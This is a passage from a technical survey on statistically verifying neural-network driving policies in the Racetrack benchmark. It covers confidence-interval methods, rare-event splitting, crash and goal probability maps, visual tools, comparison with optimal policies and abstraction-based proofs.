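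The problem also occurs on realistic models. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods on 44 standard verification problems, repeating each analysis 5,000 times at a nominal confidence of 95%. With 1,000 runs per analysis, the coverage of normal intervals was significantly below 95% on 10 problems, and as low as 90.8%. The Chow–Robbins rule fell short on 16 problems, with coverage as low as 72.3%. These tests estimated expected rewards, which can be harder to estimate than probabilities because a single rare run may have a huge value, so the figures do not carry over directly to Racetrack.

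The adaptive method did better. The 2020 article on modes called it sound. The 2024 paper, which has two of the same authors, found enough coverage in calculations but notes that there is no proof for probabilities near 0.5 and that the proof for other probabilities covers errors in only one direction. If the DSMC team used the adaptive method, the 95% confidence is probably right, though unproven. If they used Chow–Robbins, the true confidence may have been somewhat below 95% in some cells.

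### Methods with a proven guarantee

For yes-or-no outcomes such as a crash, Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval from 1934, which uses the exact binomial distribution. Its upper limit is the crash probability p at which the observed number of crashes or fewer would occur with probability κ/2, and its lower limit is the p at which that number or more would occur with probability κ/2. If 1,000 runs contain no crash and κ = 0.05, the upper limit solves (1 − p)^1000 = 0.025, so the interval runs from 0 to 0.0037. The normal interval would contain only 0.

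At the DSMC settings, the Clopper–Pearson method never needs more than 9,701 runs. This is little more than half of the 18,445 required by Okamoto's bound, and only 97 more than the normal approximation requires at p = 0.5, so a proven guarantee takes very few extra runs here.

The checker has to fix this number of runs in advance, because the guarantee no longer holds if it stops as soon as the Clopper–Pearson interval is narrow enough. It can safely save runs by working in two stages and dividing κ between them. For example, 2,000 pilot runs with κ = 0.01 estimate p to within 0.036 by Okamoto's bound. If 5% of them crash, p is at most about 0.086, and a second stage with κ = 0.04 needs roughly 3,400 fresh runs, for a total of about 5,400 instead of 9,701.

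Newer versions of modes use Clopper–Pearson by default, with the number of runs fixed in advance. Repeating the Racetrack analysis with these defaults would therefore use the same number of runs in every cell, however safe the policy is there.

Hoeffding's inequality extends Okamoto's bound from probabilities to any quantity between known limits a and b, and multiplies the required number of runs by (b − a)². The return of a Racetrack drive lies between −50 and 100 if the reward for a crash is −50, so estimating the expected return to within 1 point takes 41,500 runs.

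The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality can give a narrower interval for the same number of runs. It limits the error of the whole observed distribution, so at most a small fraction of the probability can be misplaced. Moving that fraction of the runs from the top of the distribution down to a gives the lowest possible mean, and moving the same fraction from the bottom up to b gives the highest. The resulting interval always lies inside Hoeffding's and can be half as wide. On the 44 test problems, Hoeffding's intervals were on average 1.72 times as wide.

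The inequality gives essentially no improvement for crash probabilities, since every run already has one of the two extreme values. It helps most when b is far above any value that normally occurs, although the upper end of the interval then remains loose. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues give an example in *PyDSMC* from the video game Breakout, where the total score can in principle reach 864. After 10,000 games with a mean of 25.81, the interval ran from 24.84 to 37.54.

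EBStop bounds the relative error, for example to 5% of the true value. It estimates the variance as the runs come in and can check after each run whether to stop, without losing its guarantee. PyDSMC offers all these methods but uses the standard ones, based on the central limit theorem, unless the user selects a sound method.

### Confidence for a whole map

A probability map contains hundreds of estimates, and each could be wrong. If all 990 cells of Barto-big were starting positions, 95% confidence per cell would allow up to 49.5 estimates on average to be off by more than 0.01. There are fewer starting positions than that because some cells are walls.

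The actual number of misses would probably be much lower too. With 18,445 runs and p = 0.5, an error above 0.01 has a probability of about 0.7%, which amounts to about seven of 990 cells. The adaptive method gives a similar figure. With the normal approximation, however, we could realistically expect about 50 misses. Most of these errors would be only slightly larger than 0.01, so they would hardly change a map read by its colours.

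They matter more when someone makes a claim about every cell, for example that the crash probability is nowhere above 0.1. That claim needs a joint guarantee, under which all the estimates are within ε at the same time with probability at least 95%. The union bound provides one. The probability that at least one estimate is wrong is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities, so it is enough to give each cell κ = 0.05/990. Okamoto's formula then gives

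n ≥ ln(2 · 990 / 0.05) / (2 · 0.01²) ≈ 52,900 runs per cell.

This is 2.9 times the number for a single cell, and it raises the total for the map from 18 million runs to about 52 million. With Clopper–Pearson, each cell would need around 41,000 runs. The union bound is often wasteful, but here even a calculation that relies on the cells' runs being independent would save less than 1% of the runs.

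The estimate for the worst cell is likely to be too high, because it is the highest of 990 estimates partly by chance. This matters little to an engineer who only wants to know where to train next, but anyone quoting a figure for that cell should first repeat the analysis there with fresh runs.

### Rare crashes

An error of 0.01 is small for a crash probability of 0.3 but too large to be useful for a risk of 1 in 10,000, because an estimate of 0 would be compatible with any risk up to 1 in 100. The adaptive method makes this worse because it stops early when all the runs have the same outcome. If no run crashed, it would stop after about 490 runs, which is only enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is below about 6 in 1,000.

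Generating all 18,445 runs tightens the limit on the crash probability but still can't rule out a small risk. If none of the runs crashes, the 95% upper confidence limit is the solution of (1 − p)^18,445 = 0.05, or about 1.6 in 10,000. A policy with a true crash risk of 1 in 10,000 would complete all the runs without a crash about one time in six.

Estimating such a risk to within 10% of its value means an absolute error of 0.00001. By the normal approximation, this takes

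n ≈ 1.96² · (1 − p) / (0.1² · p) ≈ 3.8 million runs,

of which about 384 would crash. The adaptive method would take about 7.9 million, and Okamoto's bound more than 18 billion. All these figures are calculations from the formulas, for a single starting cell. The policies in the Racetrack studies crash far more often than this at 20% noise, so an error of 0.01 was adequate for them. It would not be adequate for certifying a controller that is supposed to crash very rarely.

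### Importance splitting

modes has a technique for rare events, importance splitting, which spends more of the simulation on runs that are getting close to the event. An importance function assigns each state a number that indicates how close it is, and modes divides these numbers into levels. It then offers several ways of using the levels, including the two that *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) lists for it.

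- In RESTART, a run that enters a higher level splits into several copies, which continue independently from that state. A copy ends if it falls back below the level where it began. Each crash counts for less, in proportion to the number of copies.
- In fixed effort, modes generates a set number of partial runs on each level, starting from states where earlier runs entered that level. It multiplies together the fractions that moved up.

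If a crash has probability 1 in 10,000, and a run must pass through four levels to reach it, with one run in ten reaching each successive level, fixed effort can need far fewer runs than ordinary simulation. In the ideal case, where a partial run's chance of reaching the next level doesn't depend on its starting state, fixed effort achieves 10% relative precision with about 55,000 partial runs, while ordinary simulation needs 3.8 million complete runs. The reduction is smaller on real models and depends on how well the importance function identifies dangerous states.

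Finding such a function for Racetrack could be difficult. modes constructs one automatically by analysing each automaton separately and counting the steps to the rare event. But the walls are in the collision automaton, not the vehicle automaton. On its own, the vehicle automaton can receive the answer "crash" after any move, so the automatic function would probably give a fast car next to a wall no higher a value than a slow car in the open. A better function would compare the car's braking distance with the number of free cells ahead.

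Guiding the simulation with a function based only on speed and distance might still miss the weaknesses of a neural policy. A network may choose well near most walls and badly in a few unusual states, and the function would not guide the simulation towards those states. The copies of a run also differ only through the noise, since the network always picks the same action in the same state.

Splitting also weakens the statistical guarantee. Its runs no longer have the values 0 and 1, and according to the 2020 article by Budde and colleagues, modes then provides only confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem.

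In principle, modes could combine splitting with a neural policy, because splitting only changes how the simulator starts and ends its runs. Gros and colleagues do not report trying this in their Racetrack experiments, and PyDSMC has no statistical methods for rare events. Adding splitting to PyDSMC would also require a way to restart runs from states in the middle of a drive, because the Gymnasium interface it uses for simulation only requires environments to reset and take a step.

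## Maps of crash and goal probability for every starting cell

A DSMC estimate applies to one starting state. To survey a whole track, the Saarland team ran a separate analysis for each free cell, with the car starting there at rest, and coloured the cell according to the result. An engineer can see from this probability map where a policy is risky and how risky it is.

### How to read a map

The maps use eight colour bands. Klauck gives the limits for the goal probability as 0.998, 0.99, 0.97, 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The crash maps mirror these limits, with bands running from below 0.002 to 0.75 and above. The bands differ in width, so a fall in goal probability from 0.999 to 0.995 changes the colour by one band, as does a fall from 0.7 to 0.4.

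The safest colour bands are narrower than the error bound of 0.01. Under the adaptive stopping rule, a cell with a true crash probability of 0.005 has about a 9% chance of no crashes in the minimum of about 490 runs, and the map would then show it in the safest colour, one band too low. Colour differences are therefore reliable at the risky end of the scale but mean little among the safest bands.

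Neighbouring cells often have the same crash probability, because cars that start in them go on to drive through the same bends. Suppose 20% of the cars that reach the last bend before the goal crash there, and 10% crash at the bend before it. A car that starts between the two bends crashes with probability 0.2, and a car that starts before both crashes with probability 1 − 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.28. The map therefore shows a higher crash probability farther from the goal, even if the network drives perfectly between the bends. For finding the bends where the network drives badly, the places where the colour changes are often more useful than the colours themselves.

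### Crash maps of the best networks

Gros and colleagues first mapped the crash probability on all three tracks at 20% noise, using the network with the highest training return for each track. On Barto-small, the crash probability was below 0.1 in most cells but relatively high in the left-hand bend just before the goal. On Barto-big and Ring, it was above 0.5 in significant parts of the track. The crash probability generally rose with distance from the goal.

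The weak spot on Barto-small is odd because cars that start farther back have to take the same bend. If those cars crash less often than cars that start in the bend, the network must handle the bend better when cars arrive at their usual positions and speeds than when they start from a standstill inside it.

Klauck, who co-wrote the article, describes what seem to be the same maps differently in the thesis. There, the crash probability is mostly below 0.1 on Barto-big and above 0.25 over significant parts of Ring. Both accounts give the same noise level and rule for choosing the networks, and neither explains the difference.

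For Barto-big, the thesis is probably the better source because it also compares the crash map with the goal map. The comparison revealed many unfinished runs in the first half of the track, and in one area near the start line the network had learned to stop or drive in circles. This suggests that the network's main fault was idling, and that the crash map alone makes it look much better than it was. On Barto-small and Ring, every run ended in a crash or at the goal, so each cell's goal probability is one minus its crash probability.

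The team used the learning curve, which plots the average return during training, to help pick these networks. The curve combines drives from all over the track into one number, so it doesn't show how the networks perform at the bend on Barto-small or in the first half of Barto-big.

### Barto-big after 20,000 more training episodes

Engineers normally have only the learning curve to help them decide when to stop training. On Barto-big, the average return rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes (an episode is one training drive) and was highest at 90,000, so an engineer going by the curve would choose the later network.

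Gros and colleagues mapped the goal probability of both networks. The later network's goal probability was higher overall but had fallen below 0.25 in an area near the start of the track. A fault there is particularly bad because an ordinary game begins on the start line.

The average return can hide such a fall. Suppose a track has 500 free cells, and the goal probability in 20 cells near the start drops from 0.9 to 0.2 because the car now idles there. Reaching the goal from these cells takes 40 steps and earns about 68 points after discounting, so each cell loses 0.7 · 68, or about 48 points. This lowers the average over all 500 cells by only 1.9 points. If the other 480 cells each gain 3 points, the average return rises by about 1 point.

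The loss would be hard to see even without the gains elsewhere. The one learning curve that Gros and colleagues describe in detail, for Ring, shows the mean of the last 500 returns. If individual returns have a standard deviation of 30 points, that mean fluctuates by about 1.3 points by chance. Discounting also makes faults near the start less visible than faults near the goal, because a success from five steps away is worth 96 points, compared with 68 from near the start.

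A similar decline occurred on another track, Maze. In *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*, Groß, Klauck and colleagues compared a network at the end of training with the same network after 70% of the episodes. In several positions, the earlier network steered a resting car towards the goal, while the final network left it standing. The q-values had hardly changed in the undecided regions they inspected.

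Such small changes can matter because standing still for one step has almost the same q-value as accelerating. Suppose the best acceleration for a car at rest has a q-value of 60. Waiting one step before accelerating adds only one step of discounting, so standing still has a q-value of 59.4. If the network's estimates are off by just over half a point, standing still may get the highest estimate. The car then never moves, and the goal probability of that cell drops to 0.

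More training in that state should correct the mistake, since the target for standing still is then only 99% of the current estimate for standing still. But all cells share the same network weights, so training elsewhere on the track can bring the mistake back. This could also be what happened on Barto-big, although Gros and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

### Start-line and random-start training on Ring

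The team also compared two ways of starting the training drives. Every drive begins with the car at rest, either on the start line (start-line training) or anywhere on the map (random-start training). They trained one network each way on Ring, which has a top and a bottom route to the goal.

Random-start training was much faster, even though it seems harder because the network has to learn to drive from everywhere. The random-start network reached the goal shortly after training began, and its average return then rose steadily to a plateau. The start-line network first reached the goal after about 17,000 episodes, and its return did not jump until then.

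Random starts help training because the only positive reward is at the goal. Early in training, the car moves more or less at random. If half of all moves were good, a drive that needs 20 good moves in a row would succeed about once in a million attempts, while a drive that needs three would succeed once in eight. Random starts place some cars within a few moves of the goal. Once the network has learned high q-values for the cells next to the goal, a car that starts slightly farther away only has to reach those cells, and learning extends back along the track in this way. A network that trains from the start line and never reaches the goal can learn only to avoid crashing.

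Gros and colleagues point out that the final returns of the two networks are not comparable. Random-start drives are shorter on average, so discounting reduces their returns less, and the random-start network would have a higher average return even if both networks drove equally well.

The goal maps showed a difference that did not appear in either learning curve. The start-line network had not learned to drive the top part of the track at all. Its first success happened to be by the bottom route, and training favoured that route from then on. Every training drive began on the start line and headed for the bottom, so the network got almost no more practice on the top, and its return could keep rising even though it had not learned that part.

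Whether this bias is a fault depends on how the network will be used. A car that always starts on the start line may never need the top route. Gros and colleagues call the bias highly detrimental if the policy has to work across most of the track, for example because a car might start anywhere. They used random-start training for their other maps.

The comparison involves one network of each kind, and chance strongly influences which route a network learns. Groß and colleagues trained networks on River, a track with several goal lines, using different random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices in training). With one seed, the network found the upper left goal first and later drove there even when another goal was closer. With another seed, it generally drove to the nearest goal but stood still in some positions. A start-line network on Ring might well have learned the top route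 with a different seed.

### What starts at rest leave out

The map shows results only for cars that start at rest, though a car can pass through a cell at many velocities. These results still depend on how the policy handles the moving states it reaches during a run. If the network brakes too late at speed 4, and cars starting from rest often reach that speed, the map will include the resulting crashes. It gives no information about moving states that the policy never reaches from rest.

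This is good enough if every real drive starts at rest, but not if the network might take over a moving car from another driver or a collision could change the car's speed. Klauck gives an example from a position just before the final bend of Barto-small. The network was very likely to reach the goal from there overall, but not at two of the starting velocities, where it cut the corner and crashed even though neither velocity pointed straight at a wall.

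A map shows where the risk is high, but not why. Suppose two starting cells both have a goal probability of 0.5. From one, the network's first move sends the car towards a wall. From the other, the network drives well for ten moves and then takes a bend too fast. Both cells have the same colour on the map, although in the second case the mistake happens at the bend and not at the starting cell. Some of the risk may not come from the network's choices, because noise makes some crashes unavoidable. Separating out that part requires a comparison with the best possible policy.

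### Adding velocities and paths

David Groß and Stefan Gumhold built a 3D viewer for Racetrack that addresses both problems. According to the project page *TraceVis*, the user chooses a starting position and velocity and sees where the runs end. Bars on the walls show how likely the car is to crash into each cell. For a start with a crash probability of 0.3, the bars might show 0.05 at the nearest wall and 0.25 at a bend much farther on.

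Klauck used modes to estimate a separate probability for every possible end position. The starting velocities ranged from −2 to 2 in each direction, which gives 25 per cell, but Klauck left out those that led to a crash on the first move. The viewer can colour each cell by the highest or lowest crash probability over these velocities, or by the difference between the two.

TraceVis also displays the runs themselves, in three ways:

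- Stacked runs lie above one another, sorted by where they ended, with successful runs in blue and crashes in red or orange.
- The spatial view merges identical moves and draws frequent ones as higher arcs, which brings out the preferred routes.
- The space-time view uses height for time, so it reveals cars that stop or return to the same place.

Covering velocities and paths takes much more data than a simple map. For Barto-small, the computation took 17 hours on 25 virtual machines, and the stored runs filled 15.3 gigabytes. For Barto-big, Klauck kept the runs for only seven of the 25 velocities to save time.

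The largest file holds 18,270 runs from a single start. That is close to the adaptive method's maximum at the usual settings and nearly twice the Chow–Robbins rule's maximum. If Klauck used those settings here too, modes almost certainly used the adaptive method as its stopping rule.

Baier and colleagues mention using TraceVis to find out whether crashes are mainly due to bad decisions or to noise. The viewer marks each step at which an acceleration failed, but a failed acceleration in a crashed run does not prove that noise caused the crash. The runs in the largest file average 44 steps. At 20% noise, about nine accelerations fail in a run of that length, so nearly every run contains failures, including the successful ones.

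One of Klauck's examples shows why the network's decisions need to be examined as well. A car started in a narrow gap between two walls, moving left and away from the goal. The safest choice was to cancel the sideways speed first and then accelerate towards the goal. Instead, the network accelerated hard to the right, into a curve that would just miss the right-hand wall if every acceleration worked. The immediate cause of the crash was noise, which made some accelerations fail, but the network had chosen a path that left no margin for such failures.

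TraceVis also helped the team find errors in its software. In some displays, cars that started out heading straight for a wall did not crash. The cause was a wrong initial value in the vehicle automaton, which the team had introduced while modifying the JANI model for the viewer. They found another error because the displayed runs did not match the crash probabilities. According to Klauck, the team could not have found such errors with the simple maps, which do not account for starting velocities.

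### Comparing several networks with glyphs

TraceVis needs simulated runs, so comparing many networks with it is slow. Groß and colleagues therefore extended it with glyphs, small symbols that show what a network computes in each state. The simplest glyph is a drop that points in the direction of the chosen acceleration. The most detailed, the Q-Glyph, shows all nine q-values, with the value for zero acceleration in the centre and the other eight around it.

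A third glyph combines the nine values into one direction. Let aᵢ be the acceleration of action i, and let ωᵢ be its q-value divided by 100 and limited to the range from −1 to 1. The direction is then

d = (1/9) · Σ ωᵢaᵢ.

A long drop means the network clearly favours one side. If all nine actions have the same q-value, the terms cancel and the drop shrinks to a circle.

If the user selects several velocities, the program arranges small glyphs for them inside each cell. It can also stack the glyphs of several networks, which might come from different stages of training or differ in random seed or discount factor. Evaluating ten networks in 606 cells at 121 velocities, about 733,000 combinations, took 3.2 seconds.

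Glyphs can reveal correct but fragile decisions. On Maze, discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99 both seemed to work well. At 0.95, a car at rest in one dead end correctly chose to drive out, but the Q-Glyphs showed almost equal values for several actions, and Groß and colleagues settled on 0.99. A lower discount factor makes such near-ties more likely far from the goal. Sixty steps away, waiting one step lowers the discounted return by about 0.5 points at 0.99, but only about 0.2 at 0.95.

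The glyphs require no simulation, which makes them much faster than DSMC but also means they cannot replace it. They show the returns the network predicts, which can be badly wrong. The rewards in this study lay between −100 and 100, so no return could be below −100, yet some networks gave q-values below −1,500. Glyphs are better for finding suspicious states and seeing how close a decision was, but measuring how often the car crashes from those states still requires simulation.

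In a user test, 20 people who already knew about neural network training answered 84% of the multiple-choice questions about individual networks correctly. When asked to find regions where further training had made a network worse, they were right 95% of the time. These results show that people can use the glyphs, but the test had no comparison group working without them, so it didn't measure how much they help.

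### Dividing up states without a physical map

Gros and colleagues describe a probability map as a special case of a more general method, in which the analyst divides the state space into groups, picks one state from each, and runs DSMC from that state. On Racetrack, each group contains all the states with the same position, and the representative is the one at rest. They leave open how to divide the states in other problems, though they expect physical location to work in many cases. Groß and colleagues suggest using position and velocity even for systems with additional internal variables.

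When states have no physical location, an analyst could group them by another quantity that affects the outcome. For a network that assigns jobs to servers, this might be the number of waiting jobs. Klauck mentions research on Atari games that clusters states automatically. This avoids choosing a quantity by hand, but someone then has to work out what the states in each cluster have in common.

A representative state is useful only if the policy performs similarly from the other states in its group. An analyst can check this by running DSMC from several states in each group, much as TraceVis does with starting velocities. If the crash probability in a group ranges from 0.05 to 0.6, one colour cannot represent it, and the analyst should split the group, for example into slow and fast states. Alternatively, the analyst can draw the starting state at random from the group for each run. The result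 is then an average that depends on how often each state is drawn, and it can hide a fault within the group, just as a learning curve can hide a fault in one part of the track.

Traffic makes the problem harder still. *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (Gros, Groß and colleagues, 2025) extends Racetrack with other cars and randomly generated road maps. The researchers thought it very unclear how to adapt the earlier views. They recorded a set of drives and picked out the critical states, in which a collision would follow within three steps unless one of the cars changed its velocity. They grouped these states by the car's position and the number of steps before the collision.

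A study tested this view on 68 students, half of whom used a simpler display that showed the paths but not the speeds or the critical states. The first task was to classify given situations, for example as an avoidable crash, an unavoidable crash or a crash caused by noise. The group with the full view did better on all but one question, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In the second task, the students had to find an example of each type themselves. The group with the full view gave about 15% more correct answers, which was a significant difference.

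The traffic view shows how many critical states occurred at each position, not how likely a crash is there. A frequently visited position can therefore look worse than a rarely visited one even if a visit to either is equally risky. Dividing each count by the number of visits to that position would correct for this, but the result would still describe only the recorded drives.

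## Comparison with the best possible policy

To separate the risk caused by the network's decisions from the risk caused by noise, an analyst needs to know the highest goal probability that any policy could achieve from a given cell. The difference between that probability and the network's own is the risk that better decisions could remove.

### Value iteration

Let Vmax(s) be the highest goal probability from state s, and let T(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Vmax is 1 in goal states and 0 in crashed states. In every other state,

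Vmax(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · Vmax(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. For a fixed policy π the action is already settled, so the maximum disappears:

Vπ(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · Vπ(s′).

Value iteration solves the first equation by starting with a value of 1 in the goal states and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly recalculating every state's value from the previous values. After k sweeps, each state's value is the highest probability of reaching the goal within k moves, so the values approach Vmax from below. The same procedure without the maximum gives Vπ.

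For a small example, suppose a car moves right at one cell per move along a corridor that ends in a wall. A, B and C are the last three cells before the wall, and the goal line runs along the upper side of all three. In each cell, the acceleration (−1, 1) turns the car straight up into the goal if it works. If it fails, the car rolls on to the next cell, or from C into the wall. At 20% noise, the best policy tries to turn at once:

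- Vmax(C) = 0.8
- Vmax(B) = 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.96
- Vmax(A) = 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.96 = 0.992

Suppose a network picks (0, 0) in A and B and tries to turn only in C. It has one attempt wherever it starts, so its goal probability is 0.8 in all three cells.

| Start | Best, 20% noise | Late turner, 20% noise | Best, 50% noise | Late turner, 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.992 | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
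| B | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best possible policy would avoid nearly all of the late turner's risk from A but none of its risk from C. A probability map of the late turner would hide this difference, because all three cells would have the same colour. With more noise, the gap between the late turner and the best possible policy at A grows from 0.192 to 0.375, although the network's decisions are the same.

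The optimal values also show how much each decision contributes to the gap. At 20% noise, waiting in A lowers the best achievable probability from 0.992 to 0.96, a loss of 0.032. Waiting in B lowers it from 0.96 to 0.8, a loss of 0.16. The two losses add up to the gap at A. In general, the expected sum of such losses over a run equals the gap if every run ends at the goal or in a crash.

Idling is an exception to this rule. When a car is at rest, waiting for one move doesn't lower the highest goal probability that any policy can achieve, so a network that waits forever never makes a decision that lowers it. But that network's own goal probability is 0.

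### Deciding when the values are accurate

Programs commonly stop value iteration once no value changes by more than a small threshold in a sweep. The result can be badly wrong, because values that change slowly may still be far from final. Suppose that in some state each move reaches the goal with probability 1 in 10 million, crashes with the same probability, and otherwise changes nothing. The true goal probability is 0.5. But the first sweep raises the value from 0 to only 0.0000001, so a program with a threshold of one millionth stops and reports practically zero.

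Sound variants of the algorithm also compute an upper bound and stop when the two bounds are close together:

- Interval iteration runs a second sequence of values downwards from 1. On Racetrack this needs some preparation, because a resting car can choose (0, 0) and return to the same state. A value of 1 there would justify itself for ever, even if walls enclosed the car. The algorithm first merges such loops into single states.
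- Sound value iteration derives its bounds from the probability that a run is still undecided after k moves.
- Optimistic value iteration guesses an upper bound slightly above the current values and tests it. If another sweep raises none of the guessed values, the guess is a true upper bound.

Gros and colleagues computed their optimal values with mcsta, the exhaustive model checker of the Modest Toolset. They say that mcsta builds on value iteration but don't say which stopping rule they used. A serious error is unlikely on their tracks because a drive that makes progress ends fairly soon.

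### The stress test on Barto-big

Gros and colleagues used this comparison to test how a Barto-big network trained at 20% noise performed at 50% noise. They mapped the network's probability of reaching the goal at both levels and used mcsta to compute the highest possible probability at 50%. At 50% noise, the network matched the optimum only near the goal line and fell well short of it elsewhere. Even the optimal policy did not reach the goal with certainty.

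The extra noise makes speed much more dangerous. For the car braking from speed 5 in the first section, the chance of stopping in time drops from 0.33 at 20% noise to 0.03 at 50%. A car at speed 1 with three free cells ahead has four attempts to brake, and the probability that all four fail rises from 0.0016 to 0.0625. A good driver would slow down much earlier at 50% noise. The network cannot adjust because the noise level is not one of its 15 inputs.

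The gap at 50% noise therefore has at least two causes. Some of the network's decisions may have been poor even at 20%, while others were right at 20% and became wrong at 50%. Gros and colleagues don't show the optimum for 20%, so their maps don't show how close the network was to optimal under its training conditions. Computing an optimal policy for 20% noise and running it at 50% would separate the two causes. If that policy did about as badly as the network, more training at 20% would help little, and the engineers would have to train at a higher noise level.

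The training objective may also contribute, since it rewards fast driving, while the optimum depends only on the probability of reaching the goal. A policy that drives at speed 1 can maximize that probability and still have a poor training return.

According to Gros and colleagues, someone deciding whether to accept the network can either relax the stress test or reject the network and ask for retraining. Knowing the optimum helps with this choice. Suppose the requirement is a goal probability of 0.9 from every cell. If the optimum in some cell is 0.6, no network can pass there, so retraining would be a waste of time. If the optimum is 0.95 and the network achieves 0.5, a better policy exists, although a network of this size may not be able to learn it.

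Matching the optimum is not enough to justify accepting a network. From a cell where the optimum is 0.6, even the best possible policy fails in 40% of drives. Whether that is tolerable depends on how serious a failure is and whether 50% noise will ever occur in use.

This comparison is possible mainly on problems that don't require a network. Where value iteration can compute the optimum, it also yields an optimal policy, a table with one action per state. On Barto-big, such a table would reach the goal at least as often as any network. The comparison is probably most useful for testing training methods on small problems, in the hope that the findings carry over to problems too large for value iteration.

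### Computing the whole induced chain

Other methods can also examine a trained policy, and they differ in what they guarantee and what they need.

| Method | Result | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DSMC | Estimate for one starting state, with a stated error and confidence | The network's outputs and a model to simulate |
| Building the induced chain | Numerical value for every state the policy can reach | The network's outputs and memory for all those states |
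| Abstraction | Proved statement or bound for a set of states | Usually the network's weights, and a model that a solver can analyse |
| Strategy sampling | Statistical lower limit on the best achievable goal probability | A model to simulate, but no network |

The most direct alternative to sampling is to build the induced Markov chain and solve the equation for Vπ. The tool COOL-MC builds the chain by querying the network for its action in the starting state, adding the possible next states, and repeating this for each new state until no more appear. The model checker Storm then computes the probability. Like DSMC, COOL-MC treats the network as a black box.

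*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extended the approach to policies that choose at random between actions. To find the probability of moving from s to s′, the method multiplies the probability that the policy picks each action by the probability that the action leads to s′, then adds the products. COOL-MC had simplified such policies by always taking the most likely action. On a version of the video game Crazy Climber, the simplified policy had a collision probability of 0, while the original random policy had a collision probability of 1. Analysts should therefore check a policy in the exact form in which it will run, including when they use DSMC.

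Building the chain can be slow. For one problem with 15,625 states, Gross and Spieker needed about 22 minutes, nearly all of it spent building the chain rather than solving it. Their method also requires discrete states and actions and a policy without memory.

The Racetrack policies meet these requirements, and on the original tracks exact computation looks like the better choice. The whole Barto-big chain needs at most one network call for each of the roughly 437,000 states counted earlier. The adaptive stopping rule needs about 7,000 runs for a single cell with a goal probability of 0.9, or 280,000 calls if each run takes 40 moves. Two such cells would need more calls than the entire chain, which gives the values for all cells without sampling error.

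### Proving bounds with abstraction

Abstraction methods group states to avoid listing every one. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann) groups them by simple conditions such as x ≥ 7. A solver checks whether the network's chosen action in at least one state of a group leads to a state in another group. If no chain of groups connects the starting states to a crash, the policy is safe from all of them. A chain that does reach a crash doesn't prove the policy unsafe, because it may combine moves that no single drive could make. In that case, the analyst has to split the groups further.

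The experiment used Barto-small with 1,000 random starting states. Noise had to be removed because the method checks only whether a crash is possible, and with noise it always is, since any acceleration might fail. Even without noise, the method proved nothing until the conditions were so fine that each group contained a single state. Perhaps coarse groups are of little use on Racetrack because one cell or one unit of speed can decide whether a car crashes. Listing all the states that each policy could reach took less than a second.

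However, listing the states ran out of memory on all the larger problems, while predicate abstraction proved the policies for a block-stacking problem safe from every starting state.

*Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, by Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2021), had more success on Racetrack with a related technique, abstract interpretation, which follows a set of possible states through the program. One analysis covers the driving code and another covers the network, and they exchange results so that each has to consider only the situations the other allows. For each starting cell, the method tries to prove that the car reaches the goal within 50 steps, or at least that it doesn't crash. On one map, it proved that the car reaches the goal from most cells.

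That map probably shows a variant with little or no noise, because in the noisy program that Christakis and colleagues print, the acceleration can be zero at every step. A car at rest may then never move, so nobody could prove that it reaches the goal. Their maps also don't show how likely a crash is, as probability maps do. A red cell means that the method could not rule out a crash, whether the risk is 1 in a billion or 9 in 10.

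Other abstraction methods do produce probabilities. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, studied networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. They divide the continuous state space into small regions and use a verification tool to find the set A(c) of actions that the network might choose somewhere in region c. An upper bound on the collision probability then follows from

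P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ T(c, a, c′) · P(c′).

This equation resembles the one for the best policy, except that the maximum now selects the worst action the network might take. The transition probabilities are also pessimistic, because each outcome is assumed to lead to the worst region it could reach. The method splits regions in which the network might choose more than one action, to keep the bound from becoming too high to be useful. Bacci and Parker's *Verified Probabilistic Policies* (2022) proves similar upper bounds for policies that choose actions at random, but only over a limited number of steps.

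*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) is the closest match to DSMC. Its method computes proved lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching an unsafe state from the worst starting state. The method groups states and automatically refines the groups until the bounds are close together. The experiments cover versions of block stacking, a sliding-tile puzzle and a transport problem, but not Racetrack.

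The analysis finished on 16 of 32 instances within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. For four blocks and a network with 16 neurons per hidden layer, it bounded the probability between 0.37 and 0.41 after 18 seconds. With 64 neurons per layer, the size of the Racetrack networks, a similar analysis took about two hours. On many of the unfinished instances, the bounds were still 0.1 and 1, which is hardly informative. The researchers also tried five general-purpose model checkers, writing the networks out as part of the model. Only Storm solved anything, on a single instance.

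### Searching for a good policy by sampling

When the state space is too large for value iteration, lightweight strategy sampling can still search for good policies. This is the hashing technique described earlier, in which an integer stands for a whole policy. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) extended it to problems with several competing objectives. The test problems included two-objective models built on the Racetrack maps. On the largest Barto-big model, with 59 million states, exhaustive checking exceeded its one-hour limit, while sampling finished in 6 to 20 seconds.

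Speed is not much help if the sampled policies are poor, and the results don't show whether they were nearly optimal or useless. The reported error was infinite on most of the Racetrack-based models with a known exact answer. The error measure divides one value by another, so it is infinite whenever the best possible cost is 0 and the sampled policies do not achieve exactly 0, however close they come.

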